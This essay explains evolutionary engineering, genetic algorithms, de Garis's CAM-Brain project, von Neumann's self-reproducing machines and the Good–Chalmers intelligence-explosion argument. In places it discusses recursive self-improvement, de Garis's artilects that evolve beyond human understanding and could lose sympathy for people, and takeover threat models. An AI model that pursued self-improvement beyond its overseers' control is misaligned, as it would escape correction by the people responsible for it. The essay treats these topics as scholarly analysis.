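# Evolving machines smarter than their makers, and the threshold at which machines build machines

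## What evolving a machine means, and the three claims at issue

Evolutionary engineering is a way of building systems by repeated variation and selection instead of by design. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis named it and argued in the 1980s and 1990s that engineers could use it to produce artificial brains more intelligent than themselves. Earlier, the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good had argued that machines above a certain level of complexity or intelligence can build better machines without human help. The two ideas often appear together because both end with machines that surpass the people who began the process. But they depend on different mechanisms, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

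Evolution attracted AI researchers because it offered an alternative to writing the rules of intelligence by hand, which early programmers had expected to do. By the time of Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995), many in the field had concluded that those rules were too complex to write, and that it was better to program something simple and let complex behaviour emerge from it. Mitchell's examples of this approach include neural networks and evolutionary computation, which de Garis combined.

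### Neural networks, architecture and weights

A neural network is a collection of simple units joined by connections, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a number attached to it, called its weight. A unit takes the signals that reach it, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it came along, and adds up the results. In the version that de Garis and Korkin describe in *An artificial brain* (2001), the unit sends out a signal of its own if the total exceeds a threshold T:

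S₁W₁ + S₂W₂ + … + SₙWₙ > T

Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1.5. If both weights are 1, the unit fires only when both inputs are on. If both weights are 2, it fires when at least one input is on. Changing only the weights therefore changes what the unit computes.

A network's architecture is the number of units it has and the pattern of connections between them. Usually a person chooses the architecture first, and a training procedure then finds the weights. An evolutionary search can work on either.

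### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best with random changes, tests the copies and repeats. John Holland invented the method in the 1960s. *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) works through a generation with four strings of eight bits, where each string's fitness, or score, is the number of ones in it.

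| String | Bits | Score | Expected number of times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1 |

The average score is 3. To select parents, the program spins a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice proportional to its score, so the expected number of times a string is chosen is its score divided by the average. Four spins happen to give B and D as one pair of parents and B and C as another, leaving A out.

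The program then copies the strings. B and D exchange everything after their first bit, in a step called crossover, producing two offspring, 10110100 and 01101110. B and C also pass on exact copies. Mutation then flips an occasional bit. Here it flips the sixth bit of the first offspring, giving 10110000, and the first bit of the copy of B, giving 01101110. The program tests the new population and finds scores of 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average has risen to 3.5, although the best string, which scored 6, is gone.

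All the improvement came from selection, which chose four parents that averaged 4. Crossover moved ones from string to string without adding any. Both mutations did harm, as mutations usually do, a point de Garis and Korkin also make. The search still needs mutation, because all four original strings end in 0, and copying and crossover alone could never produce a string of eight ones. At Mitchell's rate of one flip per thousand bits, the necessary mutation would take a long time to appear in a population this small. Practical populations are larger, and a run typically lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more.

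Counting ones is a standard test problem called OneMax, and *Optimal Mutation Rates for the (1+λ) EA on OneMax* (2020) studies how many bits a program should flip to solve it fastest. Solving it has no practical use, since anyone can write down eight ones. Evolution becomes interesting when a person can score an answer but can't construct one. Mitchell's example is a robot that must get from the entrance of a maze to its exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move, so 200 bits encode a route. The score depends on how close to the exit the robot ends up, so the programmer doesn't need to know the route.

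The programmer does need an evaluator, which decides which variants to keep, and a poor one ruins the search. Mitchell describes how Schulze-Kremer tried to find the folded shape of a protein, Crambin, by scoring candidate shapes with a simplified formula for their energy. The algorithm found shapes with much lower energy than the real protein has, but none of them looked like Crambin, because the formula was wrong.

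Evolving a neural network requires a way to write it as a string. The weights can simply be listed in a fixed order. In 1989 David Montana and Lawrence Davis evolved a network that sorted underwater sound recordings into interesting and uninteresting ones. It had 126 adjustable numbers, so each "chromosome" was a list of 126 numbers, which they scored by running the network on 236 examples that experts had already classified. Geoffrey Miller, Peter Todd and Shailesh Hegde encoded the architecture as a square table with a row and a column for every unit, in which a 1 means that two units connect and a 0 means that they do not. Reading the table row by row gives a bit string. Its length grows with the square of the number of units, so a network of 20 units takes 400 bits and one of 1,000 units takes a million. To avoid such long strings, Hiroaki Kitano evolved a short set of growth rules from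 which a network develops, much as an organism develops from genes that do not list its cells one by one.

### Gradient descent

Today's large models come from a different procedure, gradient descent. It calculates, for each weight, how much a small increase would raise or lower a measure of error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

A simple example is a network with a single weight w that should output 3 when its input is 1. The error is (w − 3)². If w is 1, the error is 4 and its slope is 2(w − 3) = −4. The slope is negative, so raising w reduces the error. A step of one tenth of the slope's size raises w to 1.4 and lowers the error to 2.56. The next step raises w to 1.72 and lowers the error to about 1.64. A real network has many weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates all their slopes in one backward pass from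 the output.

The main difference between backpropagation and a genetic algorithm is that backpropagation's slope gives a direction for every weight at once, while a genetic algorithm receives a single score for each candidate. If one network out of a hundred does better than the rest, its score doesn't show which of its thousands of altered weights were responsible. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter, compares methods for recognising handwritten digits. It reports 98.9 per cent accuracy on unseen digits for a small network trained by backpropagation, 82.4 per cent for a simple genetic algorithm, and 98.1 per cent for a more refined evolutionary method that adjusts the spread of its own mutations as it goes. These figures come from single runs. Montana and Davis had found the opposite on their sound recordings, where evolution reached better weights sooner than backpropagation.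 Mitchell warns against generalising from that result, and other researchers of the time pointed out that genetic algorithms had not beaten the best weight-adjustment methods on tasks of this type.

Gradient descent needs an error measure with a usable slope, which many problems don't have. A network either has a connection or lacks it, with no slope between the two, so *The Basics*, another chapter of the same textbook, singles out architecture design as a task for evolution. The two methods also work well together. Miller, Todd and Hegde evolved the connections, used backpropagation to find the weights, and scored each architecture by the remaining error.

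The border between evolution and gradient-based training has become less sharp in recent years. Some evolutionary methods score many random variants and use the scores to estimate a slope. Backpropagation remains the usual way to train and fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots, according to *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025). But in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights in models with billions of weights without calculating any gradients, and report that this outperformed established reinforcement learning methods in several respects. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model, so they did not evolve one from nothing.

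### What "smarter than its maker" has to mean

Machines have long outperformed their makers at particular tasks. A pocket calculator beats its designers at arithmetic, and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, beats everyone who worked on it at both games. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman asks in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) whether this makes AlphaZero more intelligent than the engineers who built it. Few people would say it does. AlphaZero cannot design a chess program, or do anything else its makers did to build it.

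The claims about evolved and self-improving machines concern general ability, and in particular the ability to design machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes Good's reasoning that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. The converse does not hold, but a system that surpassed every engineer at building AI would be enough for the argument about machines building machines, even if it were a poor judge of character or a bad novelist.

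Klainerman objects that standard measures of intelligence leave out much of what matters, such as choosing worthwhile goals, knowing when to abandon a line of work, and inventing concepts that recast a problem. Some items on his list, such as bodily experience, seem to have little to do with engineering. Inventing new concepts is harder to dismiss, because a machine that could only optimise within a framework people gave it might improve for a while and then stop.

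People also often confuse complexity with intelligence, and treat a machine's maker as a single person. A system too complex for anyone to understand, such as the weather, need not be intelligent. De Garis and Korkin write of evolving circuits beyond the limits of what human engineers can design. That is a claim about complexity, and showing that such circuits are intelligent needs a further argument. The "maker" of a modern AI system is always a large group of people with their instruments, computers and a published literature. A machine that outperforms any single member of the group may still fall well short of the group as a whole.

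### What recursive self-improvement is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself and thereby becomes better at making the next improvement. AlphaZero's progress at chess does not qualify, because although it improved enormously, it did not become any better at improving chess programs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes increasing a system's capacity to improve from raising its performance at tasks.

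Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary a good deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) observes that the broadest definition covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Almost any technology in history would qualify, since a smith, for example, uses good tools to make better tools. The narrowest definition covers only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a test that falls between these. A system shows a recursive gain if the successor it helps to build needs less work for an improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement out of the same resources. For example, there is a gain if one improvement takes 100 hours of work and the successor can make the next one, of similar size, in 80. The process counts as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of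 systems, each helping to produce the next.

As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. The paper adds that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even to cases in which the gains soon taper off.

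### Three claims that can come apart

The evolution claim is that evolutionary search can produce machines more intelligent than the people who set it up. The threshold claim is that machines above a certain level of ability can build machines more capable than themselves, and machines below it cannot. The self-improvement claim is that self-improving systems will go on to drive technological progress, with people in a minor role.

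The evolution claim could be true without the other two, in which case the world would contain minds superior to ours but no threshold and no takeover of research. A machine better than its makers at everything would also be better at making machines, but this guarantees only that it could repeat their work and produce another of its own kind. To produce a better one, it would have to do more than they did, and the search that created it may already have reached a limit that greater intelligence cannot raise, such as the supply of computing power or an evaluator too coarse to distinguish a very good candidate from an excellent one.

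The threshold could exist even if evolution can't reach it. Evolving a machine that capable might take more computation than people could ever supply, and engineers might get there by gradient descent or direct design instead. Even beyond the threshold, people might still drive progress if each machine needed a century to build its successor.

Self-improving systems might also drive progress without evolution or a threshold. Models trained by gradient descent could take over one research task after another, with each generation modestly speeding up the next. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-amplification begins when the research system as a whole crosses a stability boundary that doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. In that model, the same AI could be on either side of the boundary, depending on the conditions around the AI.

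AI researchers remain divided over whether recursive improvement is possible and when it might come, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). There are four main positions. De Garis holds that engineers can evolve neural networks too complex for anyone to design, and so create minds greater than their own. Followers of von Neumann and Good hold that the decisive event is crossing a threshold after which machines build better machines unaided. Sceptics reply that a self-improving program runs out of improvements it can make, and they call the belief in unlimited self-improvement the bootstrap fallacy. Economists have done most to develop the fourth position, that the pace of progress depends on the returns to research, meaning how much faster a technology improves when more effort goes into it, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to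 find.

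## The case for evolving intelligence that nobody can design

De Garis starts from the size of the human brain. In *The Artilect War* (2008), he counts about 100 billion neurons, each connected to roughly ten thousand others, for a total of a quadrillion connections. He concluded that people would never specify such a thing by hand and would not have to. His argument has six steps.

1. A machine as capable as a human brain is too complex for people to design.
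2. Natural selection produced the human brain without designing or understanding it.
3. Selection needs only inherited variation and a test that ranks the variants.
4. People can supply both in electronics, where a generation takes seconds instead of years.
5. People can therefore evolve machines as intelligent as themselves.
6. Nothing in the procedure halts it at the human level, so people can also evolve machines more intelligent than themselves.

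The claim that brains are too complex to design is a reason to turn to evolution, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The claim that people can evolve a mind also assumes they have enough time and resources, since natural selection had billions of years and a whole planet. The claim that evolution can pass the human level depends heavily on the test.

In *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), de Garis calls the principle behind this argument the "complexity independence" of evolutionary algorithms. He writes that the internal complexity of the evolving system is irrelevant as long as the scores keep rising. He admits that the products tend to be black boxes and that the method may not be good science, but he expects engineers to need it once nanotechnology gives them systems with a trillion trillion components.

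The principle holds for testing, because an evaluator that scores only a network's output works the same way however complex the network is inside. But a complex system may still be harder to find than a simple one, since the scores may stop rising long before the system is complex enough for its task. De Garis assumes they won't when he writes "so long as."

### The argument from Turing to Clune

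In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to write an adult mind directly. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. He also expected the teacher to know very little about what went on inside the machine.

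Turing's experimenter therefore saves time by understanding something about the machine. De Garis gave up most of that understanding and looked to fast hardware for speed. *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) forecast that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain within one human generation, and that people would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. *Genetic Programming* (de Garis, 1991) proposed using genetic algorithms to evolve "hyper-complex systems", and eventually growing and testing electronic circuits inside special hardware that de Garis called Darwin Machines.

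De Garis's confidence came from experiments with simulated creatures. He evolved a network that made a pair of stick legs walk, then worked on LIZZY, which the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's entry on the 1991 paper describes as a lizard-like wire frame with four legs and a V-shaped antenna. One evolved network made LIZZY walk straight, and others made it turn, mate or peck at food. Further networks detected signals from prey, predators and mates, and switched the creature from one behaviour to another. He reports that almost every network he tried to evolve evolved successfully. These were small networks with well-defined tasks, so their success is little evidence of what would happen at the scale of a brain.

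The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight to guide it. Chalmers reasoned that if an unintelligent process could do this, people should in principle be able to do it much faster by using their intelligence. He did not claim to have proved this, since evolution might have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He also argued that people who had produced a human-level machine by artificial evolution could probably produce a more intelligent one by improving the evolutionary algorithm or running it for longer.

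Chalmers's premise supports the possibility of artificial minds but leaves open whether people should copy evolution's method. The computer scientist Jeff Clune argued in *AI-GAs* (2019) that they should copy a good deal of it. He described most AI researchers as looking for separate building blocks of intelligence, which somebody would later have to fit together into one enormous machine. He proposed instead an AI-generating algorithm that would start simple and produce general intelligence by itself. One part would search for neural architectures, another would search for the learning algorithms that train them, and a third would generate the environments in which they learn. Clune took life on Earth as evidence that such an algorithm can succeed, though he allowed gradient descent or other methods wherever they worked better than evolution.

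### How the CAM-Brain Machine grew a network

Unlike most of these writers, de Garis tried to build an evolved intelligence. Each network he added to LIZZY slowed the simulation on his Mac II computer, and de Garis and Korkin put the practical limit at about a dozen networks. In 1993, he started the CAM-Brain Project at the ATR laboratory in Kyoto to do the work in faster machines. CAM stands for "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which every cell updates its state at each tick of a clock, following fixed rules based on its own state and those of its neighbours.

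In the first version, the networks were trails of cells. The chromosome was a sequence of growth signals, such as "extend", "turn left" and "split", that travelled down a trail and made it grow. De Garis wrote the rules that made the cells obey the signals himself, rather than evolving them. A flat grid needed about 11,000 rules, and in December 1995 he expected a three-dimensional version to need 150,000, though he and Korkin later gave the number as over 60,000. On a workstation of the time, a network of four neurons took 6.6 minutes to grow and test, so ten candidates over 100 generations took 4.6 days.

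From this starting point, de Garis estimated that the machines of 2001 could evolve a billion neurons in about 19 months, or in two months if he had ten times as many machines. He accounted for the extra cells and faster electronics but kept the population at ten and the number of generations at 100, thereby assuming that testing 1,000 candidates would work as well for a billion neurons as for four. He called the figures lower bounds because they left out human thinking time and the need to evolve a brain in stages. They also left out the longer searches that larger networks might need.

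The version that went into hardware was much simpler. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000), written in December 1998, describes a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or 13,824. Opposite faces of the cube connect, so a branch that grows out of one side comes back in at the other. A neuron takes up one cell, and each block of twelve cells has one possible site for a neuron, so the cube can hold up to 1,152 neurons. All the other cells start out blank.

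The chromosome gives every cell six growth bits, one for each face. De Garis and Korkin explain that at the first tick, a 1 on a neuron's face turns the adjacent blank cell into the start of an axon, the branch that carries signals away from a neuron. A 0 turns it into the start of a dendrite, which carries signals in. At each later tick, a blank cell that touches a branch joins that branch if the touching face has a 1. It also stores a pointer to the cell it grew from. After several hundred ticks, the branches have filled the available space.

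Growth then stops and signalling begins. Where an axon has run into a dendrite, the two form a synapse, and signals can cross from the axon to the dendrite. Each signal is a single bit. It follows the stored pointers back along the dendrite to its neuron, where a sign bit on each face determines whether an arriving signal adds 1 to a counter or subtracts 1. When the counter exceeds a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires and the counter returns to zero.

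Six growth bits for each of 13,824 cells make 82,944 bits. Adding one bit for each possible neuron site and six sign bits for each neuron gives 91,008, the chromosome length in the machine's specification. Evolution thus determined where the neurons sat, how they were wired and which connections were negative. A run tested some tens of thousands of chromosomes, out of a possible number that has more than 27,000 digits.

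### How the machine scored a module

De Garis called one such network a module, and the person who evolved it an evolutionary engineer. The engineer supplied an input signal and the output the module should give, both as curves. Since a module puts out only 0s and 1s, the machine had to turn its output into a curve before comparing it with the target curve.

It did this by adding a fixed series of values to the curve for each 1, starting when that 1 appeared. De Garis and colleagues illustrate the method with the series 1, 4, 9, 5, −2. Suppose a module's output begins 1, 1, 0, 1. The curve starts at 1, then reaches 4 + 1 = 5 at the second tick, 9 + 4 = 13 at the third, and 5 + 9 + 1 = 15 at the fourth. The machine then added up the gaps between this curve and the target. If the target were 1, 6, 13, 13, the gaps would be 0, 1, 0 and 2, for a total error of 3. Modules with small errors became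 parents of the next generation.

The CAM-Brain Machine, built from 72 reprogrammable chips, was meant to evolve a module in about a second, while an earlier machine from MIT needed up to 69 minutes. Before it was ready, the team evolved modules in software simulations. One produced a wave with three peaks, and another output about half of a steady input signal of 600 or 400. De Garis and Korkin also gave a module a random curve to copy. It followed the curve fairly well only for a limited time, so they proposed using several modules in turn, each covering a slice of time.

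### A brain for a robot kitten

The finished modules were to control Robokoneko, a life-size robot kitten with 23 motors. The machine would copy each module into memory and run them all in rotation, loading each one, sending it its inputs and saving its outputs. A module could take inputs from up to 180 others. De Garis chose a kitten partly because anyone could judge the result, and he hoped the publicity would attract funding. He told Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, that he would consider the kitten a success if it kept an average person amused for half an hour.

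The planned size of the brain changed from year to year. The original goal in 1993 was a billion neurons by 2001, and de Garis repeated it in a seminar abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1997). The machine that was built held far fewer, and in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), de Garis moved the billion-neuron goal to about 2005.

| Date of statement | Source | Planned size | Promised date |
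|---|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | de Garis | 1 billion neurons | 2001 |
| 1997 | de Garis | 1 billion neurons, about 100 to a module | 2001 |
| December 1998 | de Garis and colleagues | 37.7 million neurons in 32,768 modules | First brain in 1999 |
| January 1999 | Bashor | 40 million neurons in up to 32,000 modules | Kitten within a couple of years |
| About 2000 | de Garis and Korkin | 75 million neurons in 64,000 modules | Kitten in about two years |
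| February 2001 | de Garis | Nearly 100 million neurons | A billion in about four years |

Who would design the brain matters more than its size. People whom de Garis called brain architects would decide what each module did and how the modules connected. De Garis and Korkin allowed an engineer 30 minutes to think up each module's function and test, or 32,000 hours for 64,000 modules, and they estimated that a team of 16 would need two years. The machine needed about a second for its share of the work on each module. Evolution would have spared the engineers from designing circuits, but they would still have had to work out, piece by piece, what a kitten's brain consists of. De Garis and colleagues call the design of that brain the project's greatest research challenge. So even a complete success would not have shown that evolution can produce a mind whose overall structure people could not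 design.

### Why the project ended

De Garis moved to Starlab, a laboratory in Brussels, in February 2000. He gave his side of what followed in the summer of 2002, in an account that Damien Broderick reposted to a mailing list as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (2002). Starlab bought one of the four CAM-Brain Machines for half a million dollars, and it arrived in the summer of 2000.

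The technical troubles de Garis describes were mundane. The building had too little air-conditioning, and switching on the machine often cut off the power. Both problems went away when Starlab moved to larger premises, but Starlab's chief executive never paid the full price of the machine, so the colleague who had designed the hardware switched it off over the internet. De Garis expected a loan to settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001. He had seen the machine running for about a month, and he writes that in that time it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

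De Garis had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and admits to bitter feelings towards both men, so his account is hardly neutral. *Hugo de Garis*, an undated profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, provides some independent support. Written while Starlab still employed de Garis, it reports serious funding problems and says that Starlab paid his salary without properly backing the brain-building work. The profile also mentions a technical constraint unrelated to Starlab. The manufacturer had stopped making the machine's central chip, so engineers could build only a few more machines to the same design.

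The work stopped when it did for lack of money, but that doesn't show the brain would have worked with more funding, because a month with the machine was far too short to try joining modules by the thousand. De Garis believed that only the funding had failed. By 2008 he was directing a successor in China, the China-Brain Project, with a budget of 3 million yuan. The plan was to evolve 15,000 modules in four years, less than half the number he had planned for the kitten ten years earlier.

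### The idea of a brain that builds itself

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) suggests that artificial intellects, which he calls "artilects", could carry out "Darwinian experiments" on themselves and keep the changes that worked. As a machine became smarter, it would redesign itself better and faster, until it reached a "take-off point" beyond which people would be to artilects as mice are to people. De Garis is sometimes credited with hoping that his artificial brain would become a machine that builds itself. This essay, written in May 1989, four years before the CAM-Brain Project began, is the closest his early writing comes to that hope.

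This is recursive self-improvement with evolution as its method, but de Garis presents it mainly as a danger. Random changes might remove any sympathy for people that the makers had built in, and nobody would understand the machine well enough to foresee this. In 2008 he still listed the unpredictability of evolved machines among the reasons for opposing them.

The kitten's brain had no such ability. In 1996 de Garis used the name "Darwin Machine" for a device that evolves its own structure, and he hoped to add new behaviours to the kitten by evolving new connections to its existing circuits. But people would have chosen each behaviour and set each test. In his 1990 essay, de Garis also asks how an artilect could judge a change to the structures at the top of its design that determine what counts as an improvement. He leaves the question open.

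### What test would select for general intelligence

The makers of the first artilect would face much the same difficulty. According to the profile on Goertzel's website, the test was the main limitation of the CAM-Brain Machine, because the engineer had to state exactly which outputs should follow from which inputs. Learning to deal with other minds, for example, has no single right output for each input. A test of this type also has a ceiling, because no module can do better than match its target with zero error. Evolution might then find a circuit that nobody could have designed, but only if the engineer could already describe the behaviour it should produce.

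Faster search would not remove the ceiling. By 2002 de Garis was claiming that quantum computers would make evolutionary algorithms redundant, since they could measure the fitness of every possible chromosome at once. This overstates what they can do, because reading out the result of such a calculation yields only one candidate. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, cuts the number of steps to roughly the square root of the number of candidates, which for a chromosome of 91,008 bits still has more than 13,000 digits. Even a search that examined every chromosome would need a definition of fitness.

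Turing's version used the experimenter's judgement, which can reward broader abilities than a target curve can. But an experimenter who understands neither of two arguments cannot tell which is deeper, and may prefer whichever sounds more convincing.

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a judge. Its test was survival and reproduction, and de Garis thought artilects might have to be selected by the same test. But bacteria pass that test very well without intelligence. Selection for survival favours intelligence only in environments where its advantages outweigh its disadvantages, so the makers would need to know which environments those are. They would also be breeding machines for their ability to survive, which is a worrying trait in machines more intelligent than their makers.

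One answer to the objection is that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that it equals 83 × 97. A computer can check a formal proof line by line even if no mathematician could have written it. The makers could therefore set problems they cannot solve and keep the machines that solve them. This defeats the strongest version of the objection, that people can never select for abilities beyond their own.

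Evolving machines on checkable problems works less well for general intelligence, because it selects for success at those problems. A population bred on factoring might become superb at factoring and nothing else. Much of what people mean by intelligence has no quick check. Nobody can score a new scientific programme or a plan for a city between one generation and the next, and checking a proof does not show whether the theorem was worth proving. Selection also requires candidates to score differently, so a problem that the whole population fails gives no basis for choosing between them. The makers would need a long series of problems, each only slightly harder than the last, and they would have to extend it past the point where they understand what comes next.

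Competition can make tests harder without people having to design new ones, because machines that play against one another face opponents that improve as they do. Nobody needs to recognise a brilliant move, because the rules determine who has won. AlphaZero surpassed its makers at chess in this way.

But beating the current opponents is not always progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of rock players can be replaced by paper players, then scissors players, then rock players again. Each generation beats the one before it, but none plays any better. Chess is less prone to this, but it rewards only skill at chess. To breed general intelligence by competition, the makers would need a contest that a specialist could not keep winning. Clune's third part, the automatic generation of environments, addresses this by continually changing the contest. The makers must then give the generator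 a standard for deciding which new environments to keep. A standard such as "neither too easy nor too hard for the current machines" is simple to measure and doesn't require the makers to understand the solutions. However, it does not guarantee progress towards general intelligence, because there may be endless moderately difficult tasks that don't contribute to it.

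## The case for a threshold above which machines build better machines

In de Garis's scheme, people choose the tests, so they have to keep thinking of harder ones. A machine that could build better machines without human help would take over that job too. Von Neumann asked in the late 1940s how complicated such a machine would have to be. Later writers asked how intelligent it would have to be, or how much it would have to know about itself.

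### Von Neumann's critical size

In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann pointed out that two contradictory claims about machines that make machines both seem obvious. (Arthur Burks edited the lectures for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published in 1966, after von Neumann's death.) The first claim is that a maker must be more complicated than its product. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and it seems that any maker must contain a full description of its product as well as the rules for making it. The second is that complexity need not fall from maker to product, because organisms produce others as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, have had far more complicated descendants.

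Von Neumann proposed that machines below a critical number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. He thought this process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". Assuming one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he put the critical number in the millions, but added that he had no good estimate.

Von Neumann counted parts as a stopgap. He wanted to measure a thing's "potentiality to do things", which he admitted was a vague idea. The count also depends on what qualifies as a part. If whole organisms qualified, there would be nothing left to explain, and if only atoms did, the question would become one about chemistry.

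### How a machine can build its equal

To show that machines above the critical size are possible, von Neumann imagined such a machine floating among an unlimited supply of parts, such as rigid bars, switches, artificial muscles, and devices that join or cut. The machine has three components and carries a description.

- The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
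- The copier, B, takes any description and produces two copies of it.
- The controller, C, starts A and B at the right times, ties the products together and cuts them loose.
- The description is a chain of parts that encodes a machine in binary, with a side piece for each 1 and no side piece for each 0. The description of a machine X is written φ(X).

The machine A + B + C starts out with φ(A + B + C) attached, and reproduction takes three steps.

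1. C starts B, which leaves the machine with two copies of φ(A + B + C).
2. C starts A, which uses up one copy and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C ties the remaining copy to the new machine and releases both.

The offspring is exactly like the parent at the start. The parent has lost its own description, but Burks notes that it could keep one if B made three copies. None of the components can reproduce alone.

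The description has to be used twice, as instructions for A and as text for B to copy, because it cannot include itself. A text that contained a complete copy of itself and anything else would be longer than itself. So φ(A + B + C) describes only the three components, and a machine that A built from it would lack a description of its own. B supplies one by copying the chain piece by piece, without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in both ways, reading genes to make proteins and copying the whole strand when they divide. The lectures predate James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 discovery of the structure of DNA.

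The machine could in principle copy itself by inspecting its own body, but the parts of a body connect in every direction, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the machine has already recorded. A chain is easier to copy because the machine can read it in order from beginning to end.

Von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any X before choosing A + B + C as the X. He argued that the scheme is therefore not circular, even though the machine contains a description of itself.

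### How a descendant can be more complex

Suppose the description also covers a device, D, that has nothing to do with reproduction. The offspring will then do whatever D does as well as reproducing. If an accident alters one element in the description of A, B or C, the offspring will probably be sterile. If the altered element is in the description of D, the offspring will have a different device, D′, and will pass it on to its own offspring because it also carries the altered description.

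D′ can be more complex than D, because A builds whatever the description specifies. The parent's makers never planned D′, yet the parent's descendants have it and can still reproduce. So a maker need not be more complex than all its descendants.

But the extra complexity comes from the accident, and most accidents would leave D′ worse than D. Repeated improvement requires a process, such as natural selection, that removes the failures. Von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for machines to have more complex descendants, but not that they will. In a later manuscript he asked whether machines built by machines could progress from less efficient types to more efficient ones. He wrote that an answer would mean little until someone had defined efficiency, and he died before finishing the manuscript.

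Von Neumann observed that a growing crystal reproduces itself in a naive sense, so he required inheritable mutation as well as self-reproduction. The university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describe his goal as a minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on early self-reproducing machines, he wanted machines that could take on arbitrary useful tasks and evolve towards more complex ones, which led him to a constructor that could build anything. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that replication alone needs much less than this. It also contains a warning that a machine able to build every machine of some class may not belong to that class, and so be unable to build itself.

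The critical size is therefore less definite than the name suggests. In 1995, Umberto Pesavento published the first full computer implementation, using a slightly modified version of von Neumann's later grid design. The machine's body took up 6,329 cells and its description 145,315. A grid cell is not the same as a floating part, so these figures do not refute the estimate of millions, but they show how much the critical size depends on the choice of parts. The number of parts is also not sufficient by itself, because the parts must be organized to build anything.

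### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good based the threshold on intelligence. In a 1965 passage quoted in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected such a machine by 2000.

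Good's phrase "even better machines" might mean only machines better than those people can design, not necessarily better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. Chalmers closes this gap in the argument as follows.

1. People design a machine, M, that is more intelligent than any person.
2. M is therefore better than people at designing machines.
3. So M can design a machine more intelligent than any machine that people can design.
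4. People designed M, so M can design a machine more intelligent than M.
5. The same reasoning applies to the machine that M designs, and to each one after it.

The weak point is the move to step 3, because the best machine a better designer can produce may be no better than the best a worse designer can produce. A chess grandmaster is a better strategist than a bright ten-year-old, but at noughts and crosses neither can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. Likewise, M might design machines faster and more cheaply than people do, but none better than itself.

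Whether machines keep building better machines depends on how much room for improvement remains. Chalmers thinks the human brain is unlikely to be near the limits of what physics allows. That is a good reason to expect room above the human level, and it makes the first few rounds of Good's argument plausible. But the search that produced the first machine smarter than its makers may stop yielding gains long before it reaches those physical limits.

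### Chalmers's premises

To state the argument more carefully, Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
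3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument, to allow for events that could interrupt the process. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it by 2040.

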